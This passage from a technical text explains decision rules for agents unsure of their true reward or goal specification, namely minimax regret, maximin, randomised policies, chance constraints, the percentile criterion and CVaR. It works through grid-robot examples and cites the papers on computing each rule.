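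Regan and Boutilier apply Savage's rule to an agent that knows only that the true reward function r belongs to some set R. They define it in three stages:

1. Regret for one reward function: regret(π, r), as defined earlier
2. Maximum regret: MR(π) = max over r in R of regret(π, r)
3. Minimax regret: MMR = min over π of MR(π)

For a list of candidate specifications, φ replaces r and the list replaces R. Expected regret takes an average at the second stage instead of a maximum.

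Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary who knows the policy chooses the reward function that maximises the agent's loss. They call this reward function the witness, and the best policy for it the witness policy. Together they show where the agent's policy is weakest and what the agent should have done instead.

They argue that the rule needs no prior, meaning no probabilities over the reward functions, and still gives a guarantee. If the minimax regret is 0.15, no other policy would have a chance of success more than 0.15 higher, whichever candidate is true. A low expected regret gives much weaker protection. In the conflicting example, the best expected regret is 0.20, but the agent that achieves it has a regret of 1 under two of the three candidates. The guarantee depends on the true goal being on the list, and the rule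 gives a far-fetched candidate as much weight as a likely one, which a later section covers.

Regan and Boutilier also suggest that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than decisions based on a prior. That seems doubtful for MDPs with uncertain rewards, because an agent with a prior can average the reward functions and solve one ordinary MDP. Minimax regret takes considerably more computation, as described below.

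### How it differs from maximin

Suppose there are two candidate goals. No policy achieves the first more than half the time, but the best policy for the second achieves it 90% of the time. The agent can choose among three policies, x, y and z.

| Policy | Success if goal 1 is true (best possible 0.5) | Success if goal 2 is true (best possible 0.9) | Lowest success | Largest regret | Expected success at even odds |
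|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| y | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.600 |
| z | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.575 |

Three reasonable rules choose three different policies here. Maximin picks x, because its lowest success rate is the highest of the three. Minimax regret picks z, because its success rate is never more than 0.15 below the best possible. An agent that gave the goals even odds and minimised expected regret would pick y.

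Maximin picks x because x has the highest minimum, though it does only 0.10 better than z under goal 1, the hard goal. The 0.40 that x gives up under goal 2 doesn't affect the choice, because its success rate there, 0.50, is still no lower than its rate under goal 1. This is the sort of choice Regan and Boutilier mean when they call maximin policies conservative.

Policy x still has an advantage, because unlike z it succeeds at least half the time whichever goal is true. This matters if a success rate below 0.5 would be a disaster, even when no policy could have done much better. Maximin suits someone who cares about the level of success itself, while minimax regret suits someone who will later judge the choice by how much better another policy would have done.

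Minimax regret and maximin agree whenever the best achievable value is the same for every candidate. If that value is c, the regret under each candidate is c − V(π, φ), so a policy that minimises the largest regret also maximises the lowest value. Yes-or-no goals that the agent can achieve for certain have c = 1. Both grid examples from Shah, Li and Shah are of this kind, so everything below about minimax regret on the grid also holds for maximin. The rules can disagree when execution failures make the best achievable values differ. For example, an unreliable gripper might limit one goal to a success rate of 95% and another to 60%.

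### The two grid examples

In the overlapping example, a run that visits W0, W1 and W2 has a maximum regret of 0, and any other run has a maximum regret of 1. Minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as expected regret. The two rules always agree when a single policy achieves the best possible value under every candidate.

In the conflicting example, every run fails at least one candidate. Every fixed course of action therefore has a maximum regret of 1, so the rule ranks them all equally. This includes a run straight into T0, which every candidate forbids.

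The tie disappears if the agent can choose at random. Suppose it visits W2 with probability q, and otherwise visits W0 and W1. It never enters T0. Its regret is then:

- q if the true goal is either of the two that forbid W2
- 1 − q if the true goal is the one that requires W2

The larger of these two numbers is smallest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.5. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin between W2 and the pair W0 and W1.

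This calculation doesn't use the probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, so the agent would still toss the coin if the W2 candidate had a probability of 0.999. The coin toss has an even chance of success whichever candidate is true. Going straight to W2 has an 80% chance of success if the original probabilities are accurate, but it is certain to fail if either of the other two candidates is true.

Random choice doesn't remove every unhelpful tie. Suppose a fourth candidate asks the agent only to avoid T0 and switch on a lamp, which it could do on every run. The maximum regret is 0.5 even if the agent always switches on the lamp, so the agent could leave it off half the time without raising the maximum. One remedy is to break ties by comparing the policies' second-largest regrets, then their third-largest, and so on.

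### Why the rule randomises

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a general formula for choosing between two actions, a and b, when neither is better in every state of the world. Here, each candidate goal is a state of the world. Let Ma be the most the agent can lose by choosing b when a is better, and Mb the most it can lose by choosing a when b is better.

Suppose the agent chooses b with probability q. Its largest regret is q × Ma over the goals for which a is better, and (1 − q) × Mb over the goals for which b is better. The first rises with q and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

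q × Ma = (1 − q) × Mb

q = Mb / (Ma + Mb)

minimax regret = Ma × Mb / (Ma + Mb)

An agent that cannot randomise has to accept a maximum regret equal to the smaller of Ma and Mb. The formula for mixing always gives a lower value, but never less than half as much. In the conflicting example, Ma and Mb are both 1, so mixing halves the maximum regret.

If x and y are the only policies available, Ma is 0.20 and Mb is 0.40. The agent should choose y two-thirds of the time, which gives a maximum regret of about 0.133, lower than z's 0.15. If z is also available, the best mixture is 80% z and 20% y, with a maximum regret of 0.12. So z has the lowest maximum regret in the table only because the table leaves out mixtures.

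Randomising matters less for the other rules. It can't beat the best single action on average, and Manski shows that under maximin it helps only in some problems. In the example with x and y, maximin still always picks x, because choosing y any of the time lowers the success rate under goal 1. Under minimax regret, the best policy for two actions always mixes them, as long as each is better than the other under some goal.

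The effect of the mixture depends on how often the agent acts. Manski first derived the formula for a planner who assigns treatments to a large population, where q is the share of people who get treatment b. This diversification ensures that some people get the better treatment, whichever one it is. A company with a hundred delivery robots could diversify in the same way by sending fifty of them to W2.

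The case for tossing a coin is weaker for one robot on one run. The regret of 0.5 is an average over the toss, and once the coin has landed, the robot follows one fixed course with a maximum regret of 1. If it then applied the rule again, it would toss the coin again. The guarantee makes sense only if the robot evaluates its policy before the toss and then sticks to the result.

Randomising also looks wrong when one of the mistakes is grave. In the earlier variant of the conflicting example, the bans on W2 protect someone working on the floor, and the third goal only requires a delivery. With equal weights, the robot would drive to W2 on half its runs. If violating a ban counts w times as much as a missed delivery, the formula with Ma = w and Mb = 1 gives a visit probability of 1 / (1 + w). The robot then visits W2 on one run in five when w is 4, and on one in a thousand when w is 999. However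 large w is, it still sometimes goes there, whereas an agent that minimises expected regret never does once w is above 4.

### Computing the policy for a list of goals

If the candidates form a finite list, the agent can find the best randomised policy with a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the visit frequencies f(s, a), where f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted.

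Visit frequencies are useful because a policy's value is linear in them. The value is r · f, the sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. A set of frequencies corresponds to a policy if each state's total frequency equals the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving there. That policy chooses a in s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

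The calculation starts from the compiled MDP of the previous section, whose states include a record of progress on every candidate. The agent first solves this MDP once for each candidate φ on its own, which gives the best achievable value V\*(φ). It then solves one linear program:

minimise m

subject to V\*(φ) − r_φ · f ≤ m for every candidate φ, and f balances in every state

Here r_φ is the reward for satisfying φ, and the optimal value of m is the minimax regret. For the dinner table of Shah, Li and Shah, the program would have 25 regret constraints, one for each formula. It would also have 774,400 balance constraints and about 6.2 million visit frequencies, one for each of the eight objects in each state. Almost all the difficulty comes from the size of the compiled MDP, which the expected-regret agent also has to solve.

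### Computing it when rewards lie in a range

If a designer gives only a range for each reward, infinitely many reward functions are possible. The worst case always occurs when every reward is at its upper or lower limit, but there are too many such combinations to list. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards and 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

Regan and Boutilier avoid the list by generating constraints only as they need them:

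1. Solve the linear program with only a few reward functions in place of the full set (the master problem). This gives a policy and a provisional value of m.
2. Find the reward function in the full set that gives this policy its largest regret (the adversary's subproblem).
3. If that regret is no larger than m, stop, because no other reward function can do more damage.
4. Otherwise, add a constraint for that reward function and go back to the first step.

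In the example with x, y and z, suppose the agent starts with x. The adversary picks goal 2, under which x has a regret of 0.40. With goal 2 as the only constraint, the solution to the master problem is y, with a regret of zero. The adversary then picks goal 1, under which y has a regret of 0.20. With both constraints, the solution is a mixture of 80% z and 20% y, with m = 0.12. No goal gives this mixture a higher regret, so the procedure stops.

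The master problem is fast to solve because it is close to the standard linear program for an ordinary MDP. The subproblem is slow because the adversary has to choose a reward function and the best policy for it at the same time, and the value to maximise contains the product of the two. Regan and Boutilier turn the subproblem into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action recording whether the adversary's policy takes that action there. The program's running time grows so quickly that exact solutions are feasible only for small MDPs.

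They also test a shortcut that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This makes the subproblem an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. In 100 runs on random MDPs of various sizes, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. On a problem of sharing computing resources between servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each calculation with the shortcut took under 3 seconds.

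The relaxed adversary may miss the most damaging reward function, so the procedure can stop early and report a minimax regret that is too low. A guarantee would require computing the final policy's maximum regret exactly, which means solving the slow subproblem at least once.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, instead start by finding every policy that is best for some reward function in the range. The adversary needs only these policies, and the minimax-regret policy is a random mixture of them. Each is best within its own region of the space of reward functions, so the algorithm finds them all by moving from region to region. It was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier. But the number of such policies can be very large, and Oh and Kim cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret over a range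 of rewards is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

### Working step by step

Planners usually solve large MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and handles one state at a time. This method suits maximin, but Regan and Boutilier avoid it for minimax regret because treating each step as a separate problem would give the adversary too much power, allowing it to choose a different reward function at each step.

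Suppose a policy makes two choices. The first adds 0.3 to its regret if goal A is true, and the second adds 0.3 if goal B is true. Only one of the goals is true, so the maximum regret is 0.3. If an adversary could switch the goal from A to B between the two choices, the maximum regret would be 0.6.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) examines when dynamic programming can minimise the maximum regret. The paper first shows that a policy's regret is the expected sum of its losses at each step, where the loss from an action is how much worse it is to take that action and then act optimally than to act optimally from the start. At each step, the planner can then choose the action that keeps the total low against the worst candidate. This minimises the maximum regret exactly if the uncertainties are independent,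 so that knowing the facts about one state and action gives no information about the facts elsewhere.

Candidate goals are not independent in this sense, because a single goal determines which outcomes count as success throughout the run. For such cases, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary switch candidates only every n steps. A larger n makes the result more accurate, but the amount of computation grows steeply. Unlike the fractional shortcut, this method never underestimates a policy's maximum regret.

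Tests of the method covered medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea, with 12 candidate forecasts of the ocean currents. Maximum regret fell as n grew. With a larger n, the method also beat the best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, probably because its policies could vary their actions over time. In all three tests, though, the uncertainty was mainly about the world (how a patient responds, where the obstacles are, which way the water flows), so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertain goals.

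### How hard the problem is

Engineers often want a deterministic, memoryless policy, which takes one fixed action in each state, because it is easier to check and approve than a random one. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even if the list of candidates is short.

The proof by Lutz and colleagues uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The task is to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Lutz and colleagues build one candidate MDP for each clause. The agent sets the variables one at a time, and it succeeds in a given MDP as soon as it satisfies that MDP's clause. Every clause is easy to satisfy alone, so the best achievable value is the same in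 every MDP. A policy has zero maximum regret only if its settings satisfy all the clauses, so anyone who can find such a policy can solve 3-SAT.

In this proof the candidates differ in how the world behaves, but a similar construction works for goals. A robot moves down a corridor once and sets each switch it passes up or down. Each candidate goal is one clause, such as "at some point, leave switch a up, or b up, or c down". The robot can achieve zero maximum regret only if some setting of the switches satisfies every goal. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a policy with zero regret has to satisfy every goal on every run.

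This is consistent with the linear program above, which is easy to solve relative to the size of the compiled MDP, because that MDP can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The corridor problem is equally hard for an agent that minimises expected regret, since the lowest expected regret is zero in exactly the cases where the lowest worst-case regret is zero. Minimax regret therefore has no special disadvantage here when the candidates are logical formulas.

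Lutz and colleagues also present an exact search algorithm, KAPS. It begins with every action allowed in every state, then repeatedly splits the possible policies into those that take a certain action in a certain state and those that don't. For each group, it works out how well the agent could still do under each candidate separately. If these results imply that every policy in the group has a larger maximum regret than the best policy found so far, KAPS discards the group.

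They gave KAPS and several older methods five minutes on each of 13 test problems. KAPS found the lowest regret, sometimes in a tie, on 11 of them, and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved that its answer was the best possible on nine problems, while the older exact method managed this on three. On the smaller disaster-rescue problem, its maximum regret was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the older exact method. On the taxi problem, the figures were 12.5 and 21.3. (Each problem has its own reward scale, so regrets are comparable only within a problem.)

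### Preparing two policies instead of one

KAPS can also prepare k policies in advance. Lutz and colleagues consider a planner who will learn which candidate is true shortly before the run, but too late to design and approve a new policy. For example, a rescue team may train for a few plans and choose one after inspecting the site. The regret under each candidate is then the regret of the prepared policy that does best under that candidate.

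In the tests, the largest improvement always came from adding the second policy. In a power-management problem with six candidates, a single policy had a maximum regret of 5.92, while a pair had zero. In Frozen Lake, an agent tries to cross slippery ice without knowing which of seven layouts of holes is real, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the other side. The best single policy had a maximum regret of 1.00 after rounding, so in at least one layout it almost never got across. Two policies again reduced the maximum regret to zero. In the other test problems, the second policy reduced regret substantially but did not always eliminate it, and further policies helped less and less.

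These figures may overstate the benefit somewhat, because Lutz and colleagues don't allow random policies. In the conflicting example, one fixed policy has a maximum regret of 1, and a coin toss reduces it to 0.5. Two prepared policies, one that visits W2 and one that visits W0 and W1, reduce it to zero if someone tells the agent the true goal before it sets off.

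## Requiring success with a set probability: chance constraints and the tolerance

A designer who can't say how much worse one failure is than another can often still say how much failure is acceptable. A courier company might promise that 95% of parcels will arrive on time without saying how bad a late one is. A chance constraint expresses this kind of promise as a requirement that a policy succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerance.

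*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the idea as a new way to plan over time under uncertainty, with an example from industry. Such plans depend on quantities unknown in advance, like future demand, and a plan that works whatever happens may be too expensive or impossible. The method therefore "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits" (Charnes and Cooper, 1963, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*).

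The advantage is clear in the earlier example where two formulas forbid a visit to W2 because someone may be working there. An agent that minimises expected regret needs a weight for how much worse it is to endanger a person than to miss a delivery, and the designer may not know whether that weight should be 100 or 10,000. With a chance constraint, the designer only has to set a limit on the probability of violating a true ban, such as 1%. The two bans have a combined probability of 0.2, which exceeds this limit, so the agent stays away from W2.

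Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, note that service industries often use measures of this kind because they are easy to interpret and match the way companies state service levels. In their example, planners who order supplies for a slow disaster such as a famine look for the smallest budget that covers expected costs with a chosen probability.

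A limit on the average cost is a weaker safeguard. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that it may not control rare runs with very high costs. For example, a policy with a cost of 1 on every run has the same average cost as a policy with a cost of 0 on 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 on the other. The first policy meets a requirement that the cost stay below 10 with a probability of at least 0.995, but the second does not.

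The drawback of this simplicity is a sharp cutoff. With a tolerance of 5%, a policy that fails 4.9% of the time is acceptable and one that fails 5.1% of the time is not, however much faster or cheaper it is. The cutoff can even give a decision-maker reason to refuse free information, as a later section explains.

### Three versions of the rule

Researchers use "chance constraint" for at least three rules, which can lead to different behaviour even with the same belief and tolerance.

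Shah, Li and Shah use a cut-off on the belief:

1. Rank the candidate specifications from most to least probable.
2. Keep them in that order until their total probability is at least 1 − δ, and drop the rest.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(φ) V(π, φ), summing only over the specifications that remain.

Their formal definition is slightly looser than this. It requires only that the kept formulas have a total probability of at least 1 − δ and that no dropped formula be more probable than a kept one, so the set of all formulas always qualifies. Their description in words suggests that they mean the smallest such set.

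A true chance constraint applies to the policy's overall chance of success:

Σ P(φ) V(π, φ) ≥ 1 − δ, summing over every specification in the support

This condition separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank them. The designer can add a second objective, such as speed or low cost, or let the agent choose freely among the acceptable policies.

The left-hand side of the constraint is the quantity an agent maximises when it minimises expected regret, so if any policy meets the constraint, the policy with the lowest expected regret does too. If that policy doesn't meet it, no policy does, and the tolerance is too strict for the current belief.

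The percentile criterion doesn't fix the required level of success in advance. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed it as a compromise between optimism and pessimism about an uncertain MDP. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study it for uncertain rewards as well as uncertain transitions. For candidate specifications, the rule is:

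choose the policy π and the number y that make y as large as possible, subject to P[V(π, φ) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − ε

The probability here is over specifications only, because V(π, φ) already averages over the runs of π. If ε is 0.05, the agent looks for the highest level of success it can reach under specifications with a total probability of at least 0.95. An ε of 0 maximises the worst case, as maximin does, and an ε of 0.5 maximises the median (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*).

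The conflicting example separates the three rules. The agent must visit W2 (probability 0.80), or visit W0 but never W2 (0.15), or visit W1 but never W2 (0.05). With a tolerance of 0.1, the results are:

| Rule | What the agent does | Probability of satisfying the true specification |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the belief | Visits W2 | 0.8 |
| True chance constraint | Finds no acceptable policy | None reaches 0.9 |
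| Percentile criterion | Tosses a fair coin between visiting W2 and visiting both W0 and W1 | 0.5 |

Under the percentile criterion, the best policy is the same coin toss as under minimax regret. The W2 goal alone covers only 80% of the belief, so to cover 90%, y has to hold for the W0 goal as well, and no run satisfies both goals. If ε rises to 0.2, the W2 goal is enough on its own, so the agent always visits W2 and y rises from 0.5 to 1.

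### Changing the tolerance in the overlapping example

In the overlapping example, the three goals are to visit W0 (0.40), W2 (0.35) and W1 (0.25), always avoiding T0. Adding the probabilities in that order gives running totals of 0.40, 0.75 and 1. The cut-off rule therefore keeps all three goals if δ is below 0.25, the W0 and W2 goals if δ is at least 0.25 but below 0.6, and only the W0 goal if δ is 0.6 or more.

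The cut-off rule therefore reduces to two earlier criteria at low and high values of δ. If δ is smaller than the probability of the least likely candidate specification, the agent keeps every candidate and minimises expected regret. Once δ is at least 1 − P(φ\*), it keeps only the most likely specification, φ\*.

In one sentence about candidates nested from strict to loose, Shah, Li and Shah write that the agent relaxes its behaviour as the risk tolerance is "decreased". They must mean "increased", because by their own definition a lower tolerance keeps more formulas.

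A true chance constraint often leaves the agent more choice than the cut-off rule:

| Tolerance δ | Places the agent must visit under the cut-off rule | Places it must visit under a true chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | W0, W1 and W2 | W0, W1 and W2 |
| 0.3 | W0 and W2 | W0 and W2 |
| 0.4 | W0 and W2 | Any two of the three |
| 0.6 | W0 | W0, or both W1 and W2 |

At a tolerance of 0.4, for example, a run that visits W1 and W2 has a 0.6 chance of satisfying the true goal, which is the minimum required. Under the cut-off rule, the same run fails the W0 goal and loses reward.

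The last column of the table covers only fixed runs, but a chance constraint also permits some random policies that a designer may not expect. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and visits all three places on heads but only W0 on tails. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so it meets a tolerance of 0.3, although half its runs have only a 0.4 chance of success. A designer who objects to this can require every possible run to satisfy goals with a total probability of at least 1 − δ.

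Shah, Li and Shah offer the cut-off rule, like the most-likely criterion, mainly to reduce computation. In the dinner-table task, a tolerance of 0.1 cut the combined records from 3,025 to 449.

### Why the cut-off rule doesn't guarantee success

The cut-off rule guarantees a success rate of 1 − δ only if one policy is certain to satisfy all the formulas the rule keeps. The success rate can be lower if those formulas conflict or if the agent sometimes fails to carry out its plan.

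In the conflicting example with a tolerance of 0.1, the agent keeps the W2 and W0 goals, whose probabilities add up to 0.95. It cannot satisfy both, so it visits W2, the more probable goal. This policy fails 20% of the time, although the designer asked for at most 10%. The problem can't be detected from the reward, because the agent's policy is optimal for that reward.

In that case, no policy could have met the tolerance. The rule can also miss the tolerance when another policy would have met it. Suppose there are four goals, A (0.30), B (0.25), C (0.25) and D (0.20), and only A and B conflict. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent needs goals with a total probability of at least 0.7. The cut-off rule keeps A, B and C, which total 0.8, and drops D.

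With those three goals, the agent can do no better than satisfy A and C, which guarantees a success probability of only 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. It could also satisfy D and reach 0.75, but D no longer earns any reward. This happens because ranking the goals by probability ignores which ones can be satisfied together.

Searching for the compatible set of goals with the highest total probability could fix this, but that is the same as minimising expected regret and requires the agent to track every formula again. It takes less computation to calculate the final policy's chance of success under the full belief. The designer can then see whether the policy meets the tolerance, though the calculation doesn't improve the policy.

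Execution failures cause a similar shortfall. Suppose the agent keeps goals with a total probability of 0.95 and one policy can satisfy all of them, but gripper errors make one run in ten fail. The guaranteed success rate is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A designer who set δ at 0.05 and took it to mean 95% success would see almost three times as many failures as expected, unless some runs satisfy the dropped goals.

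The designer can allow for this by splitting the tolerance between the two sources of failure. If the agent drops goals with a total probability of at most δ₁ and fails to satisfy the kept goals on at most a share δ₂ of its runs, its overall success rate is at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), which is never less than 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For an overall tolerance of 0.1, the designer could set δ₁ and δ₂ to 0.05 each.

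### What a 5% chance of failure means

An overall tolerance covers both uncertainty about the goal and chance events during a run, although the two lead to very different patterns of failure. Suppose goal A has probability 0.95 and goal B has probability 0.05. One policy always satisfies A and never satisfies B. Another satisfies the true goal on 95% of its runs, whichever goal that is. Both succeed with probability 0.95, so both meet a true chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.05.

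Over 100 runs with the same unknown goal, the first policy will probably never fail, but there is a 5% chance that it fails every time. The second will fail about five times whichever goal is true. A user who can correct the robot after its first mistake may prefer the first policy, while someone who sends out a hundred robots before anyone can check the results may prefer the second.

The percentile criterion separates the two sources. With ε at 0.05, the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 0.95. With ε at 0.04, the agent can no longer ignore goal B, so the first policy's score falls to 0 while the second's stays at 0.95. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz defend this separate treatment for costs that add up over many cases, where chance events tend to average out but a mistake about the underlying quantities affects every case.

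There is no general formula for choosing the tolerance. Behzadian and colleagues describe 0.05 as a common choice because it gives a meaningful guarantee without too much caution. This is a convention, and a tolerance that is sensible for folding laundry would be dangerously high for driving. With a short list of goals, the exact number may matter less than it appears to. In the overlapping example, the cut-off rule gives the same behaviour for any tolerance between 0.25 and 0.59, but raising the tolerance from 0.24 to 0.25 makes the rule drop a goal.

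The percentile criterion has the practical advantage of reporting the level of success y along with the policy. Behzadian and colleagues suggest that if y is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or use another method before deployment. A true chance constraint gives a similar warning when no policy meets it, but the cut-off rule always produces a policy and gives no warning.

### When some failures are much worse than others

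A tolerance limits the probability of failure but not its severity. Suppose the bans on W2 have a combined probability of 0.04, and the goal that requires a delivery there has probability 0.96. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent may drive to W2 whether violating a ban would scratch the floor or kill a worker.

One remedy is to set several tolerances. Lu and Yi allow any number of chance constraints in one problem, each with its own cost, budget and permitted probability of violation. The designer could, for example, accept a 10% chance of a missed delivery but only a 0.1% chance of endangering someone. This works well if the designer can list the serious failures beforehand and the belief assigns them reasonably accurate probabilities.

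Another remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. Finance researchers call the percentile itself value at risk. With ε at 0.05, value at risk is the cutoff for the worst 5% of cases, and CVaR is the average value within that 5%. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies CVaR to an agent that is unsure which reward function is correct.

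Suppose an agent can choose between a bold policy and a careful one. It assigns a probability of 0.96 to ordinary reward functions and 0.04 to one under which the bold policy does great harm.

| Policy | Value in the ordinary case (0.96) | Value in the bad case (0.04) | Average value | Value at the 5th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −40 | 8.00 | 10 | −30 |
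| Careful | 8 | 0 | 7.68 | 8 | 1.6 |

The bold policy has the higher average and the higher percentile. The harm doesn't affect the percentile because the bad case has a probability below 5%. CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes, which for the bold policy are the 4% bad case and another 1% from the ordinary case. This gives (0.04 × −40 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = −30, so the careful policy has the higher CVaR. The bold policy's CVaR would fall further if the harm were greater.

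Brown and colleagues don't recommend looking only at the worst cases, since a car that did so might never merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted mixture of the two measures:

λ × average value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ at 1, the agent maximises the average, and with λ at 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the table, the agent chooses the bold policy only if λ is above about 0.99.

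BROIL can also measure a policy's value relative to the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call this relative value baseline regret, but it differs from regret as defined earlier, and higher values are better.

The first experiment with BROIL is about when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but may cost a great deal, especially once the machine is old. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and averaged over the worst 1% of cases. An agent that maximised the average never replaced anything, while one that considered only the worst cases always replaced the parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes did so in the two stages before. Intermediate settings lowered the average value slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

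In the second experiment, an agent sees one demonstration of a route across a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stays on white, but the agent may start in a corner where a shortcut leads through red, and it doesn't know how bad red is. The agent that maximised the average took the shortcut. The most cautious agent using baseline regret avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never entered it. The most cautious agent using plain value still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also be bad and the longer route crosses more of them. So the route a cautious agent takes depends on the measure as well as on λ.

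In this experiment, BROIL had better average and worst-case results than two older methods, one of which prepares for the worst possible reward function. But Brown and colleagues designed the grid to show BROIL's benefits, and they scored every method on the same sample of reward functions that BROIL had used to optimise its policy. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BROIL works as intended, but weaker evidence that it would outperform the other methods in practice. Brown and colleagues also warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

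Javed, Brown and colleagues (*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, 2021) extended BROIL to problems with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The agent tries its current policy and scores the runs under every candidate reward function. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average, and especially under the candidates where it does worst. The extra scoring takes computation but no further trials. Javed and colleagues report that the method significantly outperformed other imitation methods when limited demonstrations left the reward very uncertain.

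CVaR loses part of the chance constraint's appeal because it requires a number for how bad failure is, such as the −40 in the table, which the designer was unable to state in the first place. If the designer instead scores every specification 1 or 0, CVaR doesn't measure severity. A fixed run that fails with probability p then has a CVaR of 1 − p/ε, or 0 if p is larger than ε, so a lower CVaR only means a higher chance of failure.

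CVaR can still change the behaviour of an agent that randomises. In the conflicting example, the agent tosses the fair coin if it averages over less than the worst 40% of cases, and always visits W2 if it averages over more. Under the percentile criterion, the agent switches at 20%. CVaR is more cautious than the percentile criterion at the same setting because CVaR never exceeds the percentile.

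### How hard each version is to compute

If the agent may randomise, a true chance constraint on yes-or-no specifications adds little work once the planner has built the compiled MDP. The chance of satisfying the true specification is a weighted sum of the probabilities of ending in each final record, so the constraint adds one linear condition to a linear program like the one for minimax regret. The main computational burden is again the size of the compiled MDP.

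The constraint is harder to handle if success means keeping a running total, such as fuel use or exposure to danger, below a limit. The probability of exceeding the limit depends on the whole run, so the planner cannot calculate it from how often the agent visits each ordinary state. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state, much as the compiled MDP adds a record of progress. They round the starting budget down and each addition to the total up, so rounding errors make the agent more careful. They also bound how much data an agent needs to learn a policy that meets the constraints. They assume that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, but do not claim that it can always do so quickly.

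The percentile criterion is harder because the agent also has to decide which specifications to give up on. Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Brown and colleagues cite this work as showing that the problem is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain.

For a finite list of specifications, a mixed-integer program can make the choice:

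maximise y

subject to V(π, φ) ≥ y − z(φ) for every φ, and Σ P(φ) z(φ) ≤ ε, where each z(φ) is 0 or 1

Setting z(φ) to 1 gives up on φ, because values lie between 0 and 1 and so the condition always holds. The specifications the agent gives up on can have a total probability of at most ε. With 25 candidates, there are about 33 million possible settings of z, but a good solver can rule out most of them without trying each one.

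The problem becomes much easier if the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is also normally distributed, and its 5th percentile is its mean minus about 1.64 standard deviations. The planner can maximise that expression directly, without a probability constraint. Charnes and Cooper called this kind of replacement a deterministic equivalent. A distribution over a short list of logical formulas is not normal, so this simplification does not apply to it.

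CVaR is easier to optimise than the percentile. Brown and colleagues formulated BROIL as a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, and solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One way to approximate the percentile criterion is to collect possibilities with a total probability of at least 1 − δ and then maximise the worst case among them. Behzadian and colleagues study this method for uncertain transition probabilities. The resulting policy is guaranteed to achieve at least the worst-case value with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

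The same idea would fix the cut-off rule by having the agent maximise its lowest success rate over the kept goals instead of a weighted sum. In the conflicting example, the agent would toss the coin and could truthfully report an even chance of success under goals that cover 95% of the belief.

The guarantee depends heavily on which possibilities the set contains. In the example with goals A to D, keeping A, B and C gives a worst case of 0.5, because A and B conflict. Keeping A, C and D gives a worst case of 1 and still covers 75% of the belief. Behzadian and colleagues make a similar point about transition probabilities, that the size of the set matters less than how much the policy's value varies within it. In their example, an action leads to one of three outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1. The set should allow only a narrow range for the probability of the bad outcome, but it can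 allow a wide range for how the remaining probability is split between the other two, because they are worth the same. Sets shaped this way gave much better guarantees in their experiments.

### Translating instructions with a guaranteed error rate

The tolerance can also apply earlier, when a program translates a person's instruction into a formula. The translator in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces a correct LTL formula with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the formula should require the robot to pick up the box and, at that moment or later, put it down in storage.

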